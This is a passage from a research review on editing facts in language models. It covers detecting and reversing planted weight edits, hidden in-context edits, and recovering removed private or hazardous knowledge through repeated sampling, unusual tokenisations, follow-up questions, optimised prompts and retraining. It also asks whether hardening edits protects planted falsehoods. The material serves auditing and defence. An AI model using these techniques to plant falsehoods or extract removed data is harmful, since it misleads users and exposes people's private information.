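The researchers trained it on 600 ROME edits from 20 relations, such as a person's profession or a company's headquarters, and tested it on 300 others. It identified the edited answer in 99.4% of cases for GPT2-XL, 97.6% for GPT-J, 96.5% for Llama3-8B and 91.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On 11 relations outside the training set, accuracy ranged from 87.5% to 99.7%. The researchers attribute these results to the same overconfidence that lets the classifier detect ROME edits.

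EditScope would return "Richard Dawkins" from a model with the *Misery* edit, but not the title of the novel. A second classifier can predict the relation, such as "author", from the edited matrix. With five possible relations, it was right 90% of the time for GPT2-XL, 92% for GPT-J and 79% for Llama3-8B. With 30 relations, accuracy fell to 65%, 57% and 27%, compared with about 4% for guessing. An auditor who learned that the edit concerned "author" and "Richard Dawkins" would have a short list of questions to ask.

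EditScope was trained on edits made to the unedited model, so anyone repeating the procedure would already have the original matrix and could find an edit by subtracting it from the edited one. EditScope would be more useful if it could be trained on one version of a model and applied to a later version, as the edit classifier can. Alternatively, the auditor could make the training edits on the suspect model itself, so that every training matrix also contains the unknown edit. The published tests cover neither case.

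### Undoing edits by dropping the largest singular values

The same researchers found a way to undo edits that requires no training. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from largest to smallest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values and give the size of each component. A ROME edit adds one rank-one matrix to W, and to override the original answer this addition has to be strong. It should therefore appear among the largest components of W′. The method removes the first k components and keeps the rest:

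W̃ = W′ − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

In GPT2-XL, the largest component was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama3-8B, where the edit was spread over several components. Removing one component therefore restored the unedited model's top word for 87% of edits in GPT2-XL but for 5% in Llama3-8B. With the best choice of the number of components to remove, up to 15, the rates were about 94% for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama3-8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B.

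The researchers found the best k, the number of components to remove, by looking at the results, which an auditor couldn't do without the original answers. This hardly matters for ROME, because removing 15 components from every model would have given results at most 1.3 percentage points below the best. Removing them also didn't lower the edited Llama3-8B's scores on six general language tests.

The method is better at removing the edited answer than at restoring the original. With 15 components removed, GPT-J gave the edited answer to 2% of the questions, its original answer to 79%, and neither to about a fifth. One edit made Llama3-8B say that the singer Doug Paisley was a citizen of Belgium. The model had originally said Canada, but after the reversal it said the United States. An answer that appears after reversal is a good lead, but the auditor can't assume that the model gave it before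 the edit.

The next table compares editors, with the best reversal result for each model. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Model | EditScope names the edited answer | Reversal restores the original top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 94.5 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Llama3-8B | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.9 |
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 99.5 | over 70 |
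| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | over 70 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 54.9 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 81 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama3-8B | 2.8 | 64 |

MEND edits, which the classifier often missed, are among the easiest for EditScope to read. AlphaEdit edits are the hard ones, because they don't make the edited answer as dominant. Reversing them still works, but it requires removing 475 of the 1,600 components in each edited GPT2-XL matrix, or 2,162 of the 4,096 in Llama3-8B. An auditor would have no obvious way to guess how many components to remove. MEMIT edits were also harder to undo when made in larger batches. After 1,000 edits at once, the best reversal rates were 59% for GPT-J, 67% for Mistral-7B and 47% for Qwen2.5-7B.

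On ROME edits, singular-value reversal roughly matched or outperformed Holmov and colleagues' weight mask, and it didn't need known edits for training.

### Finding the edited layer

EditScope and reversal assume the auditor knows which matrix somebody edited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* offers two ways to find it. The first measures how similar the rows of a matrix are. In the GPT models, a ROME edit pushes more than 80% of the rows in the same direction, so the rows become far more alike. In one group of GPT2-XL edits, their average similarity rose more than 175-fold. In Llama3-8B, about half the rows move one way and half the other, and the similarity hardly changes.

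The second check removes between 0 and 15 of the largest components and has the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages each time. The researchers counted how many different continuations each passage produced. GPT-J averaged 1.37 with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one, while Llama3-8B averaged 1.36 and 1.84. This test doesn't need a list of facts, the original weights or any knowledge of the edit. But the averages don't show how often an unedited matrix scores as high as an edited one, which an auditor would need to know, especially for Llama3-8B, where the gap is small.

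### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Removing the largest components undoes all the edits in a matrix, including honest ones. In September 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, described a method for undoing only chosen edits. It starts from the same decomposition, but instead of deleting the largest components it shrinks individual entries in their columns and rows. Each entry gets a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it, and the method then rescales each column and row to its original length:

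W_new = W_rest + σ₁ũ₁ṽ₁ᵀ + … + σₖũₖṽₖᵀ

Here ũ and ṽ are the gated versions of u and v, and W_rest contains the smaller components, which don't change. Training sets the gates by comparing the model's answers on the chosen facts with those of the same model with all its largest components removed. A penalty discourages changes anywhere in the text except the end of the subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT write their edits.

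Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits in each model and chose 50 of them to try to undo. They compared their method with removing the components completely and with using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the reference's answers. The table gives percentages for ROME and CounterFact. "Undone" is how often the model's top word for the 50 chosen facts matches the unedited model's, and "kept" is how often its top word for the other 50 matches the edited model's.

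| Method | GPT2-XL: undone | GPT2-XL: kept | Mistral-7B: undone | Mistral-7B: kept | Llama3-8B: undone | Llama3-8B: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing all large components | 95 | 21 | 84 | 31 | 79 | 31 |
| Editing back with AlphaEdit | 85 | 85 | 81 | 94 | 76 | 91 |
| Gated shrinkage | 96 | 74 | 84 | 90 | 76 | 84 |

Both selective methods kept far more of the remaining edits than complete removal did. The gates undid more edits in GPT2-XL, but editing back with AlphaEdit preserved more of the others in all three models. On zsRE, however, the gates preserved more of the other edits (77% against 47% in GPT2-XL and 93% against 77% in Mistral-7B), so neither method is clearly better overall. Results were weaker for other editors on Llama3-8B. With MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the gates undid 59% of the targeted edits and kept 55% of the others.

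Jiang and colleagues assume that somebody has already identified the edited facts and chosen which ones to undo. If the auditor mistakenly lists an honest correction, the method will remove it. Including a fact that nobody edited is probably less serious, since the reference model should give much the same answer as the suspect model.

### Falsehoods in the prompt

Weight analysis can't find an in-context edit, which an attacker or the company running a service could add to a user's question unseen.

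In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such additions from the ten highest next-word probabilities. They took 2,000 CounterFact questions, each with and without an in-context edit in front, and trained a simple classifier on half of them. F1 on the other half was 86% for GPT2-XL and 83% for both GPT-J and Llama3.1-8B. However, the edited prompts averaged 877 tokens and the plain ones about eight, so the classifier may partly have detected the long run of worked examples. An honest prompt of the same length would test this.

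They also trained "reversal tokens", placed between the added text and the question, to make the model answer as if the added text weren't there without changing its answers to ordinary questions. Tokens made of freely adjustable numbers restored the model's unedited top word in about 81% of cases for GPT-J and 84% for Llama3.1-8B, averaged over sets of one to ten tokens, and a single token did nearly as well. GPT2-XL averaged 67%, with large differences between training runs.

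A user can't send such tokens through an ordinary text interface. Tokens from the model's normal vocabulary would be more practical, but on average they restored only 38% of answers in GPT2-XL, 43% in GPT-J and below 1% in Llama3.1-8B. The most effective one in both GPT models was the marker for the start of a new text, which restored 76% of answers in GPT2-XL and 61% in GPT-J, presumably because the models have learned that text before the marker belongs to a different document. The marker had no such effect in Llama3.1-8B.

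Reversal tokens also change some answers when nobody has tampered with the prompt. On average, the adjustable tokens changed 9% to 16% of these answers, and the ordinary tokens changed 24% to 30%. Youssef and colleagues therefore suggest using reversal tokens only after a detector has flagged tampering.

### Can anyone undo an edit without the original weights?

*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao et al., May 2026), a benchmark of malicious editing, appears to contradict the reversal results. It states that edits to a model's parameters make lasting changes that are hard to revert without the original weights, and concludes that existing defences are limited. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, however, restored up to 94% of the original outputs from the edited weights alone.

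Mao and colleagues describe reversal experiments only for in-context edits, not for ROME or MEMIT edits. They used prompts, as Youssef and colleagues had done, and found partial recovery that was better on larger models but unstable and sensitive to wording. They don't discuss the singular-value method. Their statement about parameter edits is therefore an assumption, while the reversal papers report measurements across several models and editors.

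Those measurements rule out the claim for ROME edits to GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B, but they are weaker evidence against it in other cases. About half of the MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B failed to return to the original answer, reversing AlphaEdit edits requires a value of k that cannot be read off the model, and the tests started from a known layer. These cases could fairly be called "hard to revert exactly".

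The studies largely agree on detection. Mao and colleagues trained classifiers on GPT2-XL that caught ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, and in-context edits from output probabilities alone. They add that each classifier must be trained on a particular editing method and transfers poorly to others. Li and colleagues are more optimistic about transfer between editing methods, but their threshold is only 60% of the usual score, so their results are consistent with Mao and colleagues' warning.

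### Combining weights with questions

Weight analysis is most useful for deciding what to ask. Suppose an auditor receives a model with the *Misery* edit but has no trusted copy to compare it with. The test with Wikipedia passages might flag one layer as unusual. If EditScope then returns "Richard Dawkins" and the relation classifier suggests "author", the auditor can ask the model about a few hundred novels instead of 10,000 assorted facts and check its answers in a library catalogue.

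Reversal can also check individual answers. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect model and to a copy with the largest components of a weight matrix removed. If the answer about *Misery* changes from Dawkins to King while answers about similar novels stay the same, the result doesn't depend on pressure from the questioner. If a doubt prompt also brings back King, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because the tests go wrong for different reasons. A doubt prompt can mislead because the model may drop an answer to please the user, and reversal can fail because the auditor picked the wrong layer.

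Questioning covers cases that the weight tools miss. It needs only chat access and no guess about the editing method. It also applies to falsehoods planted by training on thousands of documents, although models trained that way mostly kept asserting the falsehood when challenged. The tools described here look mainly for compact edits, and a falsehood learned from 40,000 documents may not leave one oversized component in one matrix.

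The main weakness of the combination is that researchers have tested its parts separately, on edits they made themselves. They knew the editing method, usually knew the layer, and had hundreds of examples of the same kind to train on. An auditor examining someone else's model would have to guess the method first, and a wrong guess could make a tampered matrix look clean. For example, there is no reason to expect EditScope trained on ROME edits to work on a model edited with AlphaEdit.

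## How far can questioning recover what an edit was meant to remove?

A corrective edit succeeds if most users get the new answer most of the time, but a removal edit fails if even one person recovers the original answer. Suppose a developer edits 1,000 home addresses out of a model and 990 stay hidden whatever anyone asks. That 99% success rate would be excellent for corrected dates, but here it means that ten people's addresses can still be extracted.

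### Repeated tries

The questioner can also ask the same thing many times. If each try recovers the original answer with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of B tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^B

With p = 2% and B = 100, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 tries, the developer would need p to be no more than about 0.01%. Showing with reasonable confidence that p is this low takes about 30,000 tries without a leak.

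Replies to the same question differ because a chat service usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Most tests of removal have the model take the most probable token every time, so they miss an answer that turns up in one reply out of fifty. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that the first token of a removed answer matters most, because the model seldom picks it but, once it does, produces the rest of the answer with high confidence.

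They worked on unlearned models, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and defined L_k as the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. On almost every benchmark and method, L_k rose sharply with k. They summarise the rise with the curve

1 − L_k = (1 − L₁) · k^(−γ)

where a larger γ means faster leakage. This climbs more slowly than the formula for independent tries. If L₁ is 2% and γ is 0.1 (invented values), 100 replies bring leakage to about 38%, not 87%.

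The rise is slower partly because some facts are hidden better than others. An average p of 2% could mean that every fact leaks in 2% of replies, in which case 100 tries recover about 87% of the facts. It could also mean that 2% of the facts leak every time and the others never do, in which case 100 tries recover the same 2% as one try. If a developer reports only the average, users cannot tell these cases apart.

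Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a defence that samples the model repeatedly during unlearning and adds the most revealing replies to the material the model has to forget. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the defence kept leakage close to zero over 128 replies. It did less well on MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, but still beat other methods at most values of k.

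### Recognising the right answer

A hundred replies may contain the removed address along with thirty wrong ones, and the formula counts that as a success. Whether it helps the questioner depends on what the questioner can do with a list. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, described three situations in which a short list is enough:

- The questioner can test each candidate, as a thief can try several passwords on an account.
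- The questioner can act on all the candidates at once, for example by harassing someone through several possible email addresses.
- The questioner is the person concerned, or a regulator, who already knows the answer and wants it to be unobtainable.

In the email example, the wrong candidates can do harm too, because some of them may belong to other people.

The kind of reply also matters. A fact has been recovered if the model gives the original answer more often than a model that never learned it would. Questioning may instead recover only the model's willingness to answer, and what it then writes may be wrong. The model may also invent a plausible answer, such as a phone number with the right area code, that doesn't come from the removed data.

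The usual way to separate recovered facts from inventions is to compare the edited model with one trained without the data. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a test about a Polish bus route numbered 666, whose new number, 669, was in the removed news article. Three unlearned models avoided the new number when they took the most probable token each time, but each gave it in at least one of 64 sampled replies. So did the model trained without the article. A three-digit number close to the old one is not hard to guess, so finding it among 64 replies is weak evidence that the unlearned models remembered it.

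### Removed facts in GPT-J

Patil and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to recover facts after removal edits. They took 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME to remove them one at a time, by making the model answer with a meaningless word. An attack then collected B candidate answers and counted as successful if the original answer was among them.

In one attack, which needed only chat access, the researchers had a second model paraphrase the question and sampled the edited model's replies to each paraphrase. Two other attacks needed the weights and used the logit lens to read word probabilities from the model's layers. The first collected the most probable words at several layers. The second collected the words whose probability rose or fell most between one layer and the next, because a suppressed answer often becomes more probable in the middle layers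 and less probable before the end.

With 20 candidates, the chat attack recovered 29% of the removed facts, and the better of the weight-based attacks recovered 38%. The best attack already recovered 18% with one candidate. Later candidates add little because they all come from one ranked list, with the best guesses at the top. Twenty independent tries at 18% would be expected to recover 98%. Going beyond 20 candidates hardly raised the 38% rate.

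Patil and colleagues then compared six versions of ROME that handle the original answer differently. The table gives the recovery rate with 20 candidates (in per cent) and the loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts (in percentage points).

| What the edit aims for | Top words at several layers | Words that rise or fall between layers | Paraphrases (chat only) | Loss on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
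| A meaningless reply | 37 | 38 | 29 | 3.8 |
| A false answer | 99 | 100 | 20 | 9.6 |
| A low probability for the original answer | 22 | 25 | 23 | 8.7 |
| The original answer absent from the top words at chosen layers | 4 | 20 | 28 | 6.4 |
| Near-equal probabilities for all words at chosen layers | 2 | 2 | 28 | 6.3 |
| A low probability under paraphrases as well | 56 | 61 | 29 | 6.2 |

Flattening the probabilities at chosen layers cut weight-based recovery from 38% to about 2%, the best result in the study, but left recovery through the chat attack at 28%. Training on paraphrases was meant to stop the chat attack, but had no effect unless the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases as the developer. A more aggressive edit reduced recovery through paraphrases, but also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

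The row for a false answer describes the standard knowledge edit. After this edit, the original answer was still among the 20 candidates for nearly every CounterFact fact, as the suppression hypothesis predicts. On zsRE, 21% to 45% of the original answers were recoverable, so the edit's near-total failure on CounterFact doesn't hold for all facts. MEMIT did worse than ROME in most comparisons. When MEMIT replaced zsRE answers with a meaningless word, reading the layers recovered 89% of the original answers.

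These rates probably include some lucky guesses. Many CounterFact questions ask for a country, a language or a profession, so a list of 20 likely words could include the right one even if the model had never learned the fact. The main experiments have no such model for comparison. Rates are near zero under the best defence, so a list of 20 words doesn't always contain the answer by chance. But that defence makes the lists close to random, so its rates don't measure how often a list of likely words would contain the answer by chance.

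### Cutting the same question differently

Patil and colleagues worked with a 2021 model and one-word answers. In September 2026, *The Tokens Remember*, by Baser, Nawal and colleagues, tested newer models with five editing methods and one unlearning method. A model reads text as tokens, and its tokeniser normally splits a given sentence in only one way, though others are possible. "Misery" could be one token, or "Mis" and "ery". Editing methods calculate their changes from the usual split. An unusual split changes the model's internal activity at the subject's name, so it may trigger the edit only weakly while the model still understands the question.

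For each fact, Baser and colleagues tried 30 alternative cuts and counted how often the model gave its original answer. The average across five models of 8 to 13 billion parameters and six sets of facts was 38.6%, with a range of about 20% to 59%. In four of the five models, the original answers to both sets of TOFU questions returned most often after unlearning, the only one of the six methods designed to remove facts without replacing them.

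Because the 38.6% is a share of cuts, the share of facts that at least one of the 30 cuts would expose must be at least as high and could be much higher. A questioner who didn't know the original answer would still have to choose among the replies. Baser and colleagues automated this choice by discarding the replies that repeat the edited answer and taking the most common of the rest. This method found the original answer in 60.9% of cases, and the original was among the five most common replies in 74.5%. Picking cuts at random, without regard to the model's internal state, gave 30.7% and 36.9%.

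Some failures to recover the original answer have nothing to do with the edit. In Llama3-8B, unusual cuts of questions about real authors produced the original answer 70.1% of the time before a MEMIT edit and 43.8% afterwards, so the edit blocked fewer than half of the cuts that had worked. After the edit, another 26.5% of the cuts produced neither the old answer nor the new one. Those replies are inventions or errors, but they would look like recovered information to an outsider.

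The attack also helps identify which facts have been edited, because unusual cuts tend to remove edited answers but not ordinary ones. It detected edits with an average F1 of 84.2%. Unlike most weight-based auditing tools, it needs no copy of the earlier model and no examples of other edits. On CounterFact facts in Llama3-8B, it flagged 87% of the edited facts and 15% of the unedited ones. A flag therefore raises the odds that a fact was edited about sixfold, which is enough only to draw up a short list of suspected edits.

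Anyone who downloads the weights can use this method, but a customer of a chat service can't, because the service, not the customer, cuts the text. The experiments cover only public facts that the model answered correctly before the edit.

The developer can respond by editing the model again, using the cuts that succeeded. After four rounds of this, the share of successful cuts fell from 32% to 4%, but the disturbance to neighbouring facts grew 8.6-fold. Fine-tuning resisted unusual cuts better than the editing methods did, but its side effects were about 5.2 times as large. Patil and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made their edits more aggressive.

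### Private data

The most detailed recovery experiments use facts from Wikipedia, although most people associate removal with personal data. Methods for private data address a different problem, because the developer may not know what the model has memorised.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) first runs extraction tests to find personal details that the model reproduces from its training data, then edits those details out. The method needs the training data, which usually only the model's owner has. It also works only for details with a recognisable structure, such as an email address. A secret that emerges from context, like an illness that someone's letters hint at, has no single answer to edit. Any detail that the tests miss stays in the model, and a later questioner with more tries may find it.

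*PATCH* (2025) searches for the connections between a model's components that contribute most to leaks of names, locations and race, instead of listing individual details. It then sets the connections common to all three to zero or to their average value. The paper tests this on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The tool that marks the personal details in those cases is right about 86% of the time, so both the repair and the measurement can overlook some names.

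Measuring private leakage requires a way to tell which of a model's outputs are real. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on private records, tests an attack that draws 10,240 passages from the model without asking it anything. It counts a name as extracted if the name appears in the training records and the original model, sampled the same way, never produced it. The comparison with the original model removes many lucky guesses. A thief would not have the training records, and so could not use this test to separate the true names from the invented ones mixed in with them.

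A second test in the same study hides one name in a training record and has the attacker rank 50 candidates by how likely the record is under the model with each name filled in. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time, or 0.2% in the version with 500 candidates. Because the true name is always on the list, the test is a fair model of a questioner who already suspects a few people and wants to know which of them a court record is about, but a poor model of one who has no candidates in mind.

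### Unlearned hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is harder to define than an address because it consists of many related facts and skills, and developers try to remove all of it together. Researchers usually measure the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so an unlearned model that scores about 25% is doing no better than guessing and appears to have lost the subject.

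Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, checked whether follow-up messages would bring the scores back up. They tested three main unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent (training in reverse) and NPO, a related but more stable method, act on the model's answers. RMU pushes the model's internal states towards a random direction when the topic comes up.

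After the model's first answer, the researchers tried three follow-ups: telling the model when it was wrong, telling it so and also barring it from repeating the same option, and asking it to reconsider without saying whether it was right. The table gives percentage scores on the biosecurity questions. The last column gives the models' first-try scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark whose questions also have four options.

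| Model | First answer | Told it was wrong | Told, and had to change | Asked to reconsider | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 67 | 83 | 83 | 66 | 57 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25 | 59 | 76 | 41 | 25 |
| Llama, NPO | 25 | 70 | 70 | 48 | 28 |
| Llama, RMU | 27 | 32 | 54 | 27 | 55 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25 | 54 | 69 | 25 | 23 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32 | 40 | 56 | 29 | 54 |

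About half of the rise from 25% to 70% is what guessing alone would produce, because the researchers know the correct answers and object only to wrong ones. A model that knows nothing would get 25% right at first, then guess among the three remaining options and reach 25 + 75 × ⅓ = 50%. The Llama model with NPO scored 20 points above that. The neutral request to reconsider doesn't depend on knowing the answers, so it is the fairer test of what an ordinary user could do. It raised the Llama model's accuracy from 25% to 48% but did not improve Zephyr with NPO.

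The general knowledge scores suggest another explanation for the gains. Every version of gradient ascent and NPO, including those with extra training meant to protect other abilities, scored 30% or less on MMLU. These models had lost almost all ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and a follow-up message may have restored that ability rather than the hazardous knowledge. An earlier conversation helped Llama with NPO at least as much on general questions as on biosecurity ones. After a few unrelated multiple-choice questions, its general score rose from 28% to 36% and its biosecurity score from 25% to 32%. A developer would be unlikely to release a model this damaged, so the figures are better evidence of how misleading a score of 25% can be than of how much a released model would reveal.

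RMU is the more realistic case, since it left general knowledge almost intact. Questioning hardly changed its biosecurity scores. Pan and Wang suspect that these models fail to revise their answers rather than lack the knowledge, because Llama with RMU changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. That can't be the full explanation, though, because when the model had to choose a different option, it was right on 37% of the questions it had first got wrong, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Follow-up questions of this kind don't seem to recover the removed knowledge, whether or not it is still there.

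RMU has a different weakness. The edited Llama's general knowledge score fell from 55% to 23% when biosecurity questions appeared earlier in the conversation. A student who mentioned the topic in passing could find the model unusable afterward, and a questioner could identify the subject the developer had removed by checking which topics make the answers worse.

Optimised questions recover more than ordinary ones. *REBEL* (2026) uses an automated search that improves its prompts over successive rounds. Unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B that scored near 25% on standard tests of hazardous knowledge still revealed such knowledge when given the prompts it found. On TOFU, which asks about invented authors that a model can't have read about anywhere else, the search recovered 60% of the answers after one unlearning method, SimNPO. Against the most resistant method, it raised leakage from 1.75% to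 8.25%. The 8.25% figure matters as much as the 60%, because leaking one answer in twelve is far too many if the answers are dangerous.

Multiple-choice tests also overstate the danger in one respect, because picking the right answer from four options is easier than producing it unaided. A model that can pick it may not be able to write anything useful. The tests can also understate the danger, because a model that picks the wrong letters might still explain the subject in its own words.

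### Recovered willingness to answer

Some edits aim to change whether a model reveals information, without removing the information itself. Developers use these edits, called detoxification, to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. If such an edit fails, the questioner can get the model to answer, but has recovered a fact only if the answer is correct.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, tested two such editors on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, DINM, compares the model's internal states for safe and unsafe replies and edits the place where they differ. Such edits are usually scored by the share of harmful requests that get a safe reply, as judged by another model. After DINM edits, unsafe replies to 50 test requests almost disappeared, but in most models so did meaningful replies. Llama3-8B,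 Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing but repeated words, which the judge classed as safe. Only Qwen2-7B kept answering normally.

Stronger edits reduced unsafe replies but increased repetition. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification and count repetitive text as a failure along with unsafe text. Questioning such a model would recover nothing, so an auditor who looked only at that result would conclude that the edit was robust.

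Successive edits also did not reliably make the models safer. The researchers edited each model for ten harmful requests, one after another, and tested it on all ten after each edit. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. In Ministral-8B, edits for different requests interfered with each other and unsafe replies increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits.

The team also edited models in English and tested them in eight other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The protection carried over to a useful degree only in Qwen2-7B with DINM, so a user who asks in another language may find that the model behaves as if it had never been edited. The language tests used 100 requests and didn't check whether the unsafe replies were accurate, so they measure how well refusals hold but not what a questioner would learn.

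### Retraining when the weights are public

Someone who has the weights can train the model further on a few examples and see whether the removed knowledge returns. According to Pan and Wang's review of earlier work, it has returned after training on examples from the removed material, on related material, and even on harmless text about other subjects. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model for customer service could therefore undo a removal without intending to.

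*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gave unlearned versions of four models the same small amount of retraining. Sixteen versions regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on the removed subject. Fourteen of these came from the groups in which unlearning had changed the model substantially without badly damaging it. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing. Three badly damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B did not recover, gaining at most 1.2 points.

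In one other case, retraining partly repaired a badly damaged model but did not specifically restore the removed knowledge. Pan and Wang's follow-up questions leave the same ambiguity between general repair and recovery of the removed knowledge. A rise in the score on the removed subject counts as recovery only if it exceeds the rise on other subjects.

Retraining needs a check that questioning doesn't, because the examples might teach the model the answers afresh. The researcher has to test on facts that the examples don't contain. This is easier with private data than with science. Other people's addresses don't reveal a particular person's address, so if the retrained model produces that address more often than it would by guessing, it must have kept it. With biology, a few examples may let the model work out the rest from knowledge that nobody tried to remove.

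| | Questioning | Retraining on a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Chat | Full weights |
| What comes back | One answer at a time, if the question is right | Possibly a whole subject |
| Main source of error | Guesses, and agreement with the user | New learning, and repair of a damaged model |
| What the developer can do | Limit the number of tries and watch for repeated ones | Nothing after release |

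The last row changes the repeated-tries formula. A developer who runs a chat service can limit both B and p. Once the weights are public, nobody limits B. A questioner can also use unusual cuts, read the layers, drop the largest singular values or retrain the model.

Releasing a repaired version can draw attention to what the developer removed. According to Baser and colleagues, *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) recovers the subject of an edit from the difference between the model's weights before and after the edit. If the subject is a person who asked for deletion, comparing the two versions could reveal that person's name. Anyone who kept the older version could then ask it about that person, because the removal changed only the new version.

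## Does hardening corrective edits also protect planted ones?

Hardening an edit means making it hold when people rephrase the question, surround it with other text, object to the answer or search for a prompt that breaks it. Developers want this for their corrections. The argument that it would protect planted falsehoods equally well has three steps:

1. An editing algorithm receives a subject, a relation and two answers, but no motive.
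2. A hardening method therefore works the same way on a correction and on a falsehood.
3. People who plant falsehoods can use the method too.

Nothing in the design of ROME, MEMIT or their successors contradicts step 1. Step 2 doesn't quite follow from it, because a method that doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones may still work better on true ones if the rest of the model's knowledge supports them. Step 3 depends on where the hardening is applied. Some methods change the weights, so the hardening is included when the model file is copied, while others run in software around the model.

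### What hardening has achieved

Ma and colleagues tested four ways of hardening ROME on 1,000 CounterFact edits. These edits insert false statements, so every gain they measured means the model repeated a false statement more often. The "varied contexts" method adds passages and dialogues to the random lead-ins that ROME uses to calculate an edit. In "question extraction", the edited model first reduces the user's message to a factual question and then answers it. A variant uses an outside model, GLM-4, to extract the question. In "pronoun replacement", the edited model rewrites questions that use a pronoun for the subject. The table shows how often the model gave the edited answer, in per cent.

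| Input | ROME alone | Varied contexts | Question extraction | Extraction by GLM-4 | Pronoun replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 67 | 71 | 42 | 70 | 67 |
| Passage, then question | 56 | 72 | 62 | 74 | 63 |
| Passage, then question with pronoun | 21 | 29 | 45 | 67 | 37 |
| Doubt prompts | 17 | 14 | 76 | 51 | 17 |

Only the varied contexts change the weights, and they didn't help against doubt. Question extraction helped because it removes the objection before the model answers. The 76% figure is probably optimistic because the extraction instructions include an example that contains one of the test's doubt prompts almost word for word. The method may do less well when users object in their own words. Someone who uploads a tampered weights file can't include this step, but a company that runs a chatbot can use it to protect its edits, whether they are honest or not.

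Resistance to long text and resistance to objections appear to be separate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a single layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to write out the new answer. The edited answer survived a passage in 91% of cases, or 86% with a pronoun, far better than ROME, but it survived the doubt prompts in only 7%. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It tested edits to what a model says about public figures' views, such as Donald Trump's position on abortion, and across 200 test cases the edits weakened with each hostile turn. The researchers note that the editing examples were single, friendly questions and that models tend to agree with insistent users. If they are right, an editing method would have to train on arguments for its edits to withstand them.

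SAKE and MEGA best resisted doubt in the tests by Cao and colleagues. SAKE collects the model's final-layer activity on many paraphrases and implications of a fact, once normally and once after an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. It then fits a map, h → Ah + b, that gives the first set of activity the mean and covariance of the second. When a question comes in, SAKE applies the map only if the question's representation is within a threshold distance of the first set's centre. MEGA fits similar maps across a range of middle and later layers. Neither method takes into account whether the new answer is true.

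The doubt prompts suit these detectors because both prompts repeat the edited question. An objection that refers to the subject only indirectly might not trigger the map. The methods also did worse on edits about widely known people and places, for which Cao and colleagues give no doubt scores. On direct questions, MEGA succeeded in 80% of cases with GPT2-XL and 82% with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 96% and 99% for ROME. SAKE succeeded in 45% and 47%. On questions that combine the edited fact with another one, such as who the new president's son is, MEGA's two scores on LLaMA2-7B were 7% and 25%. A falsehood planted this way could withstand an auditor's objections but still conflict with the model's answers about its consequences.

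In-context edits are the easiest to argue away, and recent work has made them more robust to other edits in the prompt. In *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026) replaced the long worked examples of IKE with learned tokens on either side of the new fact. They trained these tokens to reproduce the effect of the examples, even when other edits ("distractors") came between the fact and the question. With 100 distractors, four models still preferred the edited answer for at least 98.8% of questions and paraphrases. Without distractors in training, the figure for paraphrases in Llama3-8B was 80%. However, scores on neighbouring facts dropped by 10 to 15 points in three of the four models as the distractors increased to 100. These tests contained no objections, so the tokens may be as vulnerable to questioning as the examples they imitate.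 The researchers also warn that shorter edits could make it easier for an attacker to slip text into someone else's prompt.

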